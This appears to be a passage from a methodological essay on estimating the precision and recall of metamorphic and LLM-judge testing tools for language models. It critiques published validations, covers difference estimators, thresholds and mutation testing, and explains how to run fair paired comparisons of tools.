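Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, give an example of the other kind. They asked a language model to rewrite texts without changing the correct label, and used a smaller model to check whether the two versions meant the same thing. One rewrite turned "It provides a fresh perspective" into "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The smaller model scored this pair 0.65, far above the 0.08 needed to pass, although most readers would no longer see the sentence as praise. Chen and Besenk warn that using language models both to write tests and to verify them can introduce correlated biases.

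### Precise labels, wrong total

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested whether the language and tense of a harmful request affect how models respond. They sent 480 requests in English and Hausa, a West African language, to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 64.8% of the 1,440 responses unsafe, and each of these labels is in effect a suspected bug.

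Two experts then checked 270 of the responses. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Experts: unsafe | Experts: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge: unsafe | 167 | 10 | 177 |
| LLM judge: safe | 26 | 67 | 93 |
| Total | 193 | 77 | 270 |

The experts confirmed 167 of the LLM judge's 177 "unsafe" labels, a precision of 94.4%. But the judge missed more unsafe responses than it wrongly flagged, so it labeled only 65.6% of the sample unsafe, compared with 71.5% for the experts.

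Said and Sani recognise that their totals are probably too low, but they understate how often the LLM judge missed a violation. They give a false negative rate of 9.6% and describe it as missing one violation in ten, but they calculated it by dividing the 26 misses by all 270 responses. The LLM judge missed 13.5% of the 193 unsafe responses, or about one in seven. Said and Sani also report a kappa of 0.692 between the two experts. Their table gives the same kappa between the LLM judge and the experts, so the published figure may not describe the experts' agreement with each other.

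Chen and Besenk's filter has the same weakness, but worse. Crowdworkers found that 179 of the 189 rewrites it accepted (94.7%) had kept their label, but so had 66 of the 108 it rejected. This is acceptable for a filter, since losing some good tests does little harm. But it would be a poor way to estimate how many rewrites are valid, because the filter accepted 64% of them, while 82% were valid based on the crowdworkers' answers.

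### A sample unlike the full run

Broadwater and Broadwater checked GPT-4o-mini against one of the authors, who had trained on the benchmark's scoring rules and did not see GPT-4o-mini's labels. The two agreed on 80.0% of 200 responses, with a kappa of 0.598. The author confirmed 81.1% of the failures that GPT-4o-mini flagged, and GPT-4o-mini flagged 76.0% of the failures that the author found.

These figures imply that GPT-4o-mini flagged 90 of the 200 responses, or 45%. In the full runs, it flagged only 7.5% of responses from one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.63% from the other, Gemma 3n E4B. The 200 responses therefore can't be a simple random sample of the runs.

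Error rates from the sample can't credibly correct the failure rate for the full run, because the correction assumes that the full run resembles the sample. Two ways of making the correction give very different results. In the sample, GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 16% of the responses that the author considered safe. Using that rate and the sensitivity of 76.0% to correct Qwen's reported failure rate of 7.5% gives −15%. The author also considered 21% of the responses that GPT-4o-mini passed to be failures, and applying that share to the full run gives a failure rate of about 25%.

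Rare false alarms also matter more when a tester counts requests with at least one failure instead of counting failed responses. For Gemma, 5,610 requests produced no failure in a first run of five responses per request, but 214 of them produced at least one in a separate run of 150 per request. If GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged one safe response in 4,000 at random, that alone would account for about 200 of the 214. A check of 200 responses can't rule out such a low error rate. But an LLM judge probably repeats its mistakes on the same request, so the false alarms would affect fewer requests. People could read the flagged responses for those 214 requests to see how many are real failures.

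### Perfect agreement with an imperfect answer key

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made the LLM judge's task easier by giving it reference answers. A language model wrote questions and answers using web search and Python code, and GPT-5.2 compared each tested model's response with the reference answer. Five people with computer science backgrounds each labelled the same sample of these comparisons, and GPT-5.2 matched the human labels every time.

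This shows that GPT-5.2 could tell whether two answers matched, but a report is also false if the reference is wrong. The same five people checked the references separately and found 93.6% of them correct.

The remaining 6.4% of references, which are wrong, account for a larger share of the reported failures when the tested model makes fewer errors. If every wrong reference made a model appear to fail, wrong references would explain about 8% of the reported failures for an older Mistral model with an error rate of 81%. They would explain about 22% for GPT-5.2, which had an error rate of 29% when Huang, Jiang and colleagues tested it. These are upper limits, because a tested model sometimes makes the same mistake as the reference and passes, so the tool misses a real error.

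### Judging a relative

Said and Sani had GPT-4o relabel 150 responses to test whether Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge, favoured Gemini 3 Pro. Both judges rated 40% of Claude's responses safe, but Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe while GPT-4o rated 18% safe, a difference that Said and Sani call a kinship bias.

The evidence for that is weak. If the 150 responses included 50 from each model, the difference comes from four responses, and it doesn't show which LLM judge was right about them. Human labels for the same responses would show which was right, and would be worth collecting whenever the judge and the tested model come from the same company.

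Agreement between two LLM judges is a weak substitute for human judges. Broadwater and Broadwater applied a second set of scoring rules to responses from another benchmark, and the two sets of labels matched for 95.8% to 98.8% of responses. But GPT-4o-mini applied both sets of rules, so if it misunderstood a request, both labels could be wrong. They rightly describe the result as evidence that the procedures are consistent, not that either is correct.

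### Is the question at fault?

*On the Limits of Scale* used LLM judges to find out why larger vision-language models failed on questions that smaller ones answered correctly. GPT-5.4 labelled 1,300 of these apparent failures and attributed 2.6% to a faulty or ambiguous question. Claude Opus 4.6, the second LLM judge, attributed 10.5% to the question. Three authors labelled a sample of 127 and, by majority, attributed 15.7% to the question and considered the other 84.3% genuine errors.

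The paper's percentages don't establish its conclusion that people find more faulty questions than either LLM judge does, though the conclusion may be true. The 127 included extra questions that an LLM judge had already flagged, so we should expect a higher rate there than in the full 1,300. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority on 112 of the 127, so it could have flagged anywhere from 5 to 33 of them as faulty, compared with the majority's 20.

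The instructions may also have made the LLM judges reluctant to attribute a failure to the question. The prompt presented one model's answer as incorrect, asked why that model had failed, and reserved the "bad or ambiguous" category for cases with strong evidence. As with human judges, it is safer to have the LLM judge answer the question before it sees the expected answer or the model's answer.

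### Many model labels and a few human ones

Suppose a tool files 10,000 reports and an LLM judge accepts 88% of them. People label a random 400 and accept 80%. The LLM judge accepted 87% of the same 400, so it was 7 points too generous. The corrected estimate is:

88% + (80% − 87%) = 81%

This is one point higher than the human figure because, by chance, the LLM judge accepts a slightly smaller share of the reports in the sample than in the full list.

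In general, let *f*(*b*) be 1 if the LLM judge accepts report *b* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *v*(*b*) be the human verdict. If the LLM judge labels *N* reports and people label a random *n*, then:

*p̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*b*) + (1/*n*) Σ (*v*(*b*) − *f*(*b*))

The first sum covers all *N* reports and the second covers only the *n* that people checked. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator, and machine learning researchers know it as the simplest form of prediction-powered inference. It doesn't require separate estimates of the LLM judge's sensitivity and specificity. On average it gives the same precision that people would find by labelling all *N* reports, no matter how bad the LLM judge is, although a bad judge makes the margin of error wider.

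The standard error is:

SE = √(*s*²_d/*n* + *s*²_f/*N*)

Here *s*²_d is the variance of the differences between human and LLM verdicts, and *s*²_f is the variance of the LLM verdicts. The second term is usually tiny. It is zero if the LLM judge labels the tool's whole list and the tester only wants the precision of that list.

For true-or-false verdicts, the first variance is easy to calculate. If people alone accept a share *a* of the checked reports and the LLM judge alone accepts a share *c*, then:

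*s*²_d = *a* + *c* − (*a* − *c*)²

Suppose that, of the 400 reports in the example, the LLM judge accepts 10% that people reject, and people accept 3% that the LLM judge rejects. The two then disagree on 13% of reports, and the margin of error is 3.5 points, slightly less than the 3.9 points from the human labels alone. If they disagreed on 9% of reports, with the same 7-point gap, the margin would fall to 2.9 points. If they disagreed on 20%, it would rise to 4.3 points, and the tester would do better to ignore the LLM judge.

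The combined estimate is more precise than one from human labels alone when *s*²_d is smaller than *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of the human verdicts. If people and the LLM judge accept the same share of reports, this happens when the correlation between their verdicts is above 0.5. With equal shares, the correlation equals Cohen's kappa, so researchers can use kappa to check whether adding the LLM judge helps, a practical use it lacks in many studies.

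A tester can also give the LLM labels less weight. The estimate is then the human figure plus *λ* times the difference between the LLM judge's rate on all reports and its rate on the sample. A *λ* of 1 gives the simple formula, and a *λ* of 0 gives the human figure. The best value is the covariance of the human and LLM verdicts divided by the variance of the LLM verdicts. The table shows how many human labels each method needs to match the margin from 400 human labels alone, if the human and LLM judges accept the same share of reports and the LLM judge labels every report.

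| Correlation between verdicts | Simple formula | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 560 | 364 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 300 |
| 0.7 | 240 | 204 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 76 |

With the best weight, even a mediocre LLM judge saves some work. But the tester has to estimate that weight from the human sample, so the method is less reliable when the sample is small.

An accurate LLM judge can still add little if the tool is very precise. Suppose the judge labels 95% of real bugs and 95% of false alarms correctly. If the tool's precision is 80%, the simple formula cuts the human labels needed by about 70%. If the precision is 95%, the formula saves no labels, because the judge's mistakes are as common as the false alarms. Using the best weight, about 0.5, would still save about 45% of the labels in that case.

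### Which of these samples would work?

The correction is only valid if people label a random sample of the reports, or if the tester weights a stratified sample to match the full list. Most of the published validations don't meet this condition.

| Study | What people checked | Does it give a rate for the full set? |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Limits of Scale* | 127 apparent failures, with extra doubtful ones | Not without weights |
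| Broadwater and Broadwater | 200 responses, 100 from each model | No, GPT-4o-mini flagged far more of them than in the full runs |
| Said and Sani | 270 responses, a stratified random sample | Probably, the LLM judge's rate was close to its overall rate |
| Huang, Jiang and colleagues | Stratified samples from two search methods | Not without weights |
| Chen and Besenk | 383 rewrites from several methods | Not without weights |

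We can correct Said and Sani's overall figure if we treat their sample as a simple random one. The LLM judge called 64.8% of all responses unsafe, and in the sample the experts' rate was 5.9 points higher than the LLM judge's, so the corrected rate is 70.7%, with a margin of 4.3 points. The experts' labels alone give 71.5%, with a margin of 5.4 points. To reduce that margin to 4.3 points, the experts would have had to label about 420 responses instead of 270.

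The correction also has to come from the same tool and model as the reports. Chen and Besenk compared their complete filter, which also checks fluency, with human verdicts for each way of altering a text. When a program inserted words at random, the filter passed 31.4% of the results, but people considered only 8.6% valid. When a language model inserted the words, the filter passed 37.3% and people considered 41.3% valid. A single average correction would overestimate the share of valid random insertions and underestimate the share for the language model's insertions.

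### Is agreement between people the ceiling?

People often disagree with each other, so occasional disagreement with a person isn't a good reason to reject an LLM judge. Many researchers therefore treat the rate at which people agree with each other as the most they can expect from an LLM judge, and they argue that a judge that reaches this rate can replace one of the people.

This comparison is fair only if each human judge is tested the same way as the LLM judge. In *On the Limits of Scale*, GPT-5.4 matched the three authors' majority on 88.2% of the 127 failures. The published counts imply that the individual authors matched it on 93% to 98%, but each author's own vote counted toward that majority. It is fairer to leave one person out, then compare both that person and the LLM judge with the others. On average, two authors agreed on about 90% of the failures. Based on the published figures,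 GPT-5.4's average agreement with a single author could be anywhere from 83% to 91%, so it may or may not have reached the human level.

Raw agreement can also make a useless judge seem nearly as reliable as a human. An LLM judge that labelled all 127 failures "genuine" without reading them would have matched the majority on 84.3%, as often as Claude did. The lowest agreement between any two authors was only slightly higher, at 86.6%. A test of whether an LLM can replace a human judge should therefore require it to do clearly better than a baseline that always gives the most common label.

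An LLM judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If each person is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, two of them agree on 82% of reports. A perfect LLM judge would agree with each of them on 90%, and with the majority of three on 97.2%. An LLM judge with this higher agreement may be more accurate than people, or it may have learned a mistaken rule that they share, and we can't tell which from agreement alone.

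A more serious objection for anyone estimating precision is that the direction of the disagreements matters. If two people disagree on 12% of reports and each is the stricter one half the time, their precision estimates are identical. An LLM judge that also disagrees with a person on 12% of reports, but always by accepting what the person rejects, overstates precision by 12 points, even though its agreement rate has reached the supposed ceiling. The tester should look at the average difference between human and LLM verdicts as well as how often they differ.

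Agreement between a model and a human judge can also depend on the human's training. When one author checked GPT-4o-mini's judgments, agreement was 74.1% before the author trained on the scoring rules and 80.0% afterwards. The responses may have differed between the two studies, but the author's training could explain the whole improvement, so neither figure measures GPT-4o-mini alone.

Matching the agreement between human judges is a very low standard when those judges often disagree. In Delcourt and colleagues' study, experts gave the same label to only 65% of the design issues they checked, so an LLM judge could match that rate while disagreeing with a person on more than a third of the issues. That result would give little reason to trust either the LLM's labels or the experts'.

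It helps to score the LLM judge separately on reports where the human judges were unanimous, because a verdict that contradicts all of them is much stronger evidence of a mistake than one that matches a minority of them. In *On the Limits of Scale*, the counts imply that all three authors agreed on 108 of the 127 failures.

When people disagree about a report, the tester can ask the LLM judge to estimate what share of people would call it a bug. Among reports where the judge answers 60%, about 60% of the human labels should be "true". An LLM judge that always picks the majority label would agree with more individual labels, but its answers wouldn't show that four in ten people see no bug.

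## What does precision leave out when tools are compared?

A developer who chooses a testing tool by precision alone may pick one that finds far fewer bugs. Ji and colleagues used NLPLego and CheckList to test RoBERTa on question similarity, with roughly 250,000 tests from each tool. CheckList was more precise (95.8% versus 91.8%), but it found an estimated 16,727 bugs, while NLPLego found 126,551.

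Which tool is better depends on what the developer wants. A developer with time to read 500 reports would confirm about 479 if they came from CheckList and 459 if they came from NLPLego, so CheckList has a slight advantage. NLPLego is better for finding as many of RoBERTa's mistakes as possible, even though it also produces about 11,300 false reports, compared with about 730 from CheckList.

CheckList's lead in precision is also uncertain. The 4-point difference has a margin of error of 3.3 points if judges read 400 reports from each tool, and 4.7 points if they read 200 from each. The difference in yield, the number of real bugs reported, is more than sevenfold, which is far too large to be sampling error.

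### Raising the threshold

A tester can often make a tool more precise by having it report only the most suspicious cases. STP, the translation testing tool from Zhang and colleagues, files a report if shortening a sentence adds more new words to its translation than a threshold allows. With a threshold of 0, its precision on Google Translate was 64.5%. The table shows the results at the strictest settings.

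| Threshold | Reports | Real errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 433 | 381 | 88.0% |
| 10 | 129 | 118 | 91.5% |
| 12 | 52 | 50 | 96.2% |

Raising the threshold from 8 to 12 removes 50 false reports, but it also removes 331 real ones. The removed reports have a precision of 87%, barely lower than the 88% for the whole list. A developer willing to read the whole list has no good reason to drop these reports.

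A batch of reports is worth reading if its precision multiplied by the value of a confirmed bug is greater than the effort of reading one report. If a confirmed bug is worth the time it takes to read two reports, any batch with a precision above 50% is worth reading. The tester should look at the precision of the extra reports that a looser threshold adds, because the average precision of the whole list can be high even when those extra reports aren't worth reading.

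Thresholds can also make a comparison unfair. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that STP reached 80.9% precision on Google Translate with a threshold of 6, while the best of five competing tools reached 63.2%. But they tried seven thresholds for STP and list only one result for each competitor. One of those competitors, the tool by He and colleagues, became much more precise in its own study when they made it stricter. A fairer comparison would set every tool to produce the same number of reports, or show precision and yield for each tool at several thresholds.

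### Bugs per test or bugs per seed

Yield also depends on what the tester holds constant. *Metamorphic Testing of Image Captioning Systems via Image-Level Reduction* (Xie, Li and Chen, 2023) tests programs that write captions for photographs. Its tool, REIC, crops, stretches or rotates a photograph, then checks whether the new caption mentions the objects that remain in view and omits the rest. The paper compares REIC with MetaIC, an older tool that pastes an extra object into the photograph.

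MetaIC needs free space for the new object, so it could use only 46 of 300 photographs from one collection. It made 121 tests from them, and 116 revealed a real violation in a captioning program called Show and Tell. REIC used all 300 photographs. With cropping alone, it made 900 tests and revealed 292 real violations. MetaIC therefore did much better per test (96% compared with 32%), but REIC found more than twice as many violations from the same 300 photographs. REIC would suit a tester who has few photographs, while MetaIC might suit one who has plenty but pays for every caption.

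Ji and colleagues kept the number of tests roughly equal, but NLPLego took about 65 times as long as CheckList to generate its question similarity tests. In that time, CheckList could have processed many more seed questions, if the tester had them.

### Which bugs does the tool find?

Ji and colleagues argue that CheckList's question similarity bugs are less valuable because most are alike. Usually, the model confuses names, places or numbers. But Ji and colleagues didn't count the kinds of bug either tool found or grade how severe the bugs were. NLPLego's bugs on this task also have something in common, since in every case the model treated a question and a longer version of it as equivalent.

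A common kind of bug can also be serious. In one of NLPLego's published examples, a model equates "Why did Trump purge members?" with "Why did Trump purge members of his cabinet?" A question-and-answer website that merged these two questions would probably do little harm, but if it merged a question about visas for Austria with one about visas for Australia, some readers would get the wrong advice.

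Variety is fairly easy to measure. Xie and colleagues counted the distinct objects in the reported violations, so a tool got no extra credit for reporting the same missing object many times. When REIC chose rotations that differed more from each other, the number of distinct objects for Show and Tell rose from 361 to 427.

Precision counts every confirmed error equally, whatever its severity, and severity takes more judgement to assess. Zhang and colleagues sorted STP's confirmed errors into five types and found that over 40% were words left untranslated, but the types don't show how much harm an error does. In one example, Google Translate turned a retailer's "locations" into "business locations", which few readers would mind. In another, it left out that parents of students can borrow "as much as they need", which was the point of the sentence.

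Judges who have already read a report could also grade the bug as trivial, misleading or harmful, which would take little extra time. They should grade it without knowing which tool found it. Researchers could then publish how many bugs of each grade each tool found.

### Does NLPLego miss nothing?

Ji and colleagues write that NLPLego has no false negatives in reading comprehension or question similarity, which would mean that it never passes a wrong answer. Their reason is that they had the correct answer for every test. For reading comprehension they used the labelled answers in SQuAD 2.0, and for question similarity the expected answer was always "different".

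This does avoid a problem that Cho and colleagues had with LLMorph, where about 27% of tests passed although the source answer was wrong. NLPLego can catch such errors in reading comprehension because it compares the model's answer with a labelled one.

However, the claim is true only if the expected answers are always right, and NLPLego's false positives show that they aren't. In reading comprehension, 55% of the false positives arose because NLPLego had changed the meaning of the passage, and with it the correct answer. A model that still gives the old answer is wrong but passes the test. Similarly, if NLPLego adds a phrase that doesn't change a question's meaning, a model that labels the two questions "different" is wrong but passes.

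RoBERTa passed about 125,000 of NLPLego's question similarity tests. If 8.2% of those pairs really had the same meaning, the same percentage as the share of reports that were false, NLPLego missed about 10,000 errors. The true number is probably lower, because a competent model will usually label such questions as having the same meaning, which produces a false report instead of a pass.

LLMorph misses many more errors. When the source answer was wrong, only a little over a quarter of the tests broke their relation. The next table, calculated from Cho and colleagues' rounded figures, compares tests with wrong source answers to tests with right ones.

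| Task | Relation broke when the source answer was right | Relation broke when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 12% | 13% |
| Natural language inference | 18% | 21% |
| Sentiment analysis | 27% | 28% |
| Relation extraction | 31% | 34% |

Within each task, the relation broke almost as often when the source answer was right as when it was wrong, so a violation is hardly any evidence that the source answer is wrong. This makes sense if a model's wrong answers are about as stable as its right ones. The follow-up answers had no labels, so the table doesn't give LLMorph's recall for all errors.

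### Labelling what the tool passed

The most direct way to estimate recall is to have people check tests that the tool didn't report. Xie and colleagues labelled all 27,000 of their tests, 900 for each combination of five captioning programs, two collections of photographs and three ways of altering a photograph. Three graduate students independently checked whether the objects in each caption matched the photograph, then discussed their disagreements.

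For Show and Tell, one collection and cropping, the results were:

| | Real violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| REIC reported it | 292 | 23 |
| REIC did not report it | 86 | 499 |

Precision was 292/315, or 93%, and recall was 292/378, or 77%. Recall was between about 70% and 90% in most of the other combinations. If we count each object separately instead of each test, precision in this example falls to 89% and recall to 75%.

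Checking a random sample would have taken much less work. If the students had checked 100 of the 585 unreported tests, they would have found about 15 violations. The Wilson interval for 15 out of 100 is 9.3% to 23.3%, which implies 54 to 136 missed violations and a recall of 68% to 84%. This method assumes that the sample is random and that the judges notice errors in tests that haven't been flagged.

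Xie and colleagues also count a violation as missed only if the two captions break the metamorphic relation and REIC fails to report it. If a program calls a rhinoceros an elephant in both captions, the relation holds, so REIC has missed nothing by this definition. Their recall therefore measures how well REIC checks its own relation, and a tool could have high recall while missing most captioning errors.

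### Pooling what several tools find

Another approach is to run several tools on the same seeds, combine the errors they find and calculate the share each tool found. Zhang and colleagues report recall for errors in the translations of the original sentences, which all six of their tools shared. The table gives the results for Google Translate, with STP's threshold at 0.

| Tool | Precision | Recall |
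|---|---|---|
| STP | 64.5% | 73% |
| TransRepair | 63.2% | 7% |
| CAT | 61.1% | 58% |
| PatInv | 61.0% | 2% |
| SIT | 58.0% | 12% |
| RTI | 42.0% | 19% |

STP and TransRepair have nearly the same precision, but STP found about ten times as many errors. Zhang and colleagues define recall as the share of all real errors in the 1,200 translations, which leaves open whether people read every translation or only those that a tool had reported. If they read only the reported ones, the recall figures are too high, because the total excludes errors that no tool found.

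The overlap between two tools can help estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose tool A finds 60 errors, tool B finds 50, and 30 of these are the same, so together they find 80. If B's errors are a fair sample of all errors, A's recall is about 60%, because it found 30 of B's 50. That implies about 100 errors in total, of which both tools missed about 20. Calculating A's recall from only the 80 known errors would give 75%, which is too high. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them appear in a second catch.

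This estimate assumes that the tools find errors independently. If both mainly find the easy errors, their findings overlap too much and the estimated recall is too high. If they find different kinds of error, the estimated recall is too low.

The tester must also count only errors that both tools had a chance to find. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, STP, SIT, PatInv, RTI and CAT together found 14,837 distinct wrong translations in Google Translate and Bing Microsoft Translator. Only about 5% of these came from more than one tool. But most of the errors were in translations of sentences that a tool had altered, and a tool can't find an error in a sentence that only another tool created.

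### Planting defects

Testers can also plant known defects and count how many the tool finds, a technique called mutation testing. Delcourt and colleagues used it to evaluate the LLM judges whose reports about class diagrams they had also checked by hand. They made 547 copies of 50 diagrams and planted one defect in each copy. A program created some of the defects by deleting a class or reversing a relationship, and a language model created others by adding something that didn't belong, such as a class from an unrelated field.

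The same models, given the same prompts, then looked for design issues in every copy. A program compared the wording of each reported issue with a short description of the planted defect to decide whether an LLM judge had found it. Overall, the LLM judges found 82.4% of the planted defects.

| Model | Planted defects found | Precision in the manual check |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.3-codex | 87.1% | 63.7% |
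| gpt-5-mini | 86.6% | 35.5% |
| gemma4:e4b | 73.4% | 31.6% |

Delcourt and colleagues compared how the two methods ranked the six combinations of model and prompt. The rankings agreed on 11 of the 15 pairs, and the correlation between the scores was 0.624. Six combinations are too few to support their view that the methods are largely consistent. Two unrelated rankings of six items agree on at least 11 pairs about 14% of the time, and a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.4 to 0.95.

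There is also little reason to expect the rankings to match, because finding planted defects tests recall. gpt-5-mini found almost as many planted defects as gpt-5.3-codex, although its reports were much less precise. Delcourt and colleagues point out that an LLM judge that reports many issues is more likely to mention the planted one, even if most of its other reports are wrong. An LLM judge that listed every conceivable fault would find every planted defect, but it would be useless in practice.

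The method assumes that planted defects are about as hard to find as natural ones. In this study, the LLM judges found 97.8% of attributes added from an unrelated field but only 62.3% of missing attributes, so a different mix of defects would have given a different overall rate. A planted change may also do no harm. Delcourt and colleagues inspected 79 difficult cases and found that ten of the changes had barely made the diagram worse.

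Planting defects would reveal less about a tool like LLMorph. The tool would always detect a change to one of two matching sentiment labels but never the same change to both, so its measured recall would depend almost entirely on how often the tester changed both.

### False positive rates from 0% to 57%

Published precision figures are hard to compare even when the tools do similar work. Cho and colleagues collected the lowest and highest false positive rates from 15 studies of metamorphic testing for language tasks.

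| Task | Studies | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 8 | 0% | 57% |
| Question answering | 4 | 0% | 38% |
| Recognising names in text | 1 | 2% | 20% |
| Working out which words refer to the same thing | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Several tasks (NLPLego) | 1 | 2% | 8% |

LLMorph's average false positive rate was 38%. Cho and colleagues say this is comparable to the earlier rates and conclude that metamorphic testing doesn't produce substantially more false positives for large language models than for older language software. The collected rates are weak evidence for this conclusion. LLMorph's rate is within the range for translation, which Cho and colleagues didn't test, but it is nearly five times NLPLego's highest rate. The studies also differ in what they count as one report, how they sampled reports and who judged them.

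Zhang and colleagues' comparison shows how much the choice of seed sentences alone can matter. They took 200 sentences from earlier studies, including He and colleagues' paper introducing SIT, and collected 1,000 new ones from news articles. The table shows the precision of SIT and CAT on Google Translate, calculated from the published counts.

| Sentences | SIT | CAT |
|---|---|---|
| 200 from earlier studies | 79% | 67% |
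| 1,000 new ones | 45% | about 60% |

The tools, the translator and the group of judges were the same for both sets, but SIT was clearly better on the old sentences and clearly worse on the new ones. Perhaps He and colleagues adjusted SIT to suit the sentences they first tested it on. Someone who saw only one of these rows would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

RTI checks whether a phrase keeps its translation in different contexts. Its false positive rate was at most 22% in the study that Cho and colleagues list, but 58% for Google Translate in Zhang and colleagues' study. The rate was still about 30% on the 200 older sentences, so the new sentences explain much, but not all, of the increase. Google Translate may have changed between the studies, or the judges may have been stricter.

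### A fair comparison

To compare two tools fairly, researchers should run both on the same seeds and the same version of the model, at about the same time. They should merge duplicate reports by the same rule, then mix the two tools' reports and give them to the same judges, who shouldn't know which tool produced each one. Zhang and colleagues came close to this by using common seeds and mixing the reports, but they published no uncertainty intervals for the differences between tools.

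Those intervals should be paired, meaning they compare the two tools seed by seed. Some seeds are difficult for the model, so both tools find bugs in them, and pairing removes this shared variation. Suppose two tools run on 200 seeds, and we count the seeds in which each finds at least one real bug.

| | Tool B finds a bug | Tool B finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A finds a bug | 60 | 30 |
| Tool A finds none | 10 | 100 |

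Tool A finds a bug in 45% of seeds and tool B in 35%. If *a* is the share of seeds in which only A finds a bug and *c* is the share in which only B does, the standard error of the difference for *n* seeds is:

SE = √((*a* + *c* − (*a* − *c*)²)/*n*)

Here *a* is 0.15 and *c* is 0.05, which gives a margin of 6.0 points around the 10-point difference. Treating the results as two independent samples would give a margin of 9.6 points, which the difference only just exceeds.

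Precision needs a different calculation because the tools file different numbers of reports for each seed. The researchers can draw 200 seeds at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculate both tools' precision from all the judged reports on those seeds. They repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences in precision as the interval. The interval accounts for seeds that produce many similar reports because each draw keeps all of a seed's reports together. If the interval includes zero, the data don't show which tool is more precise.
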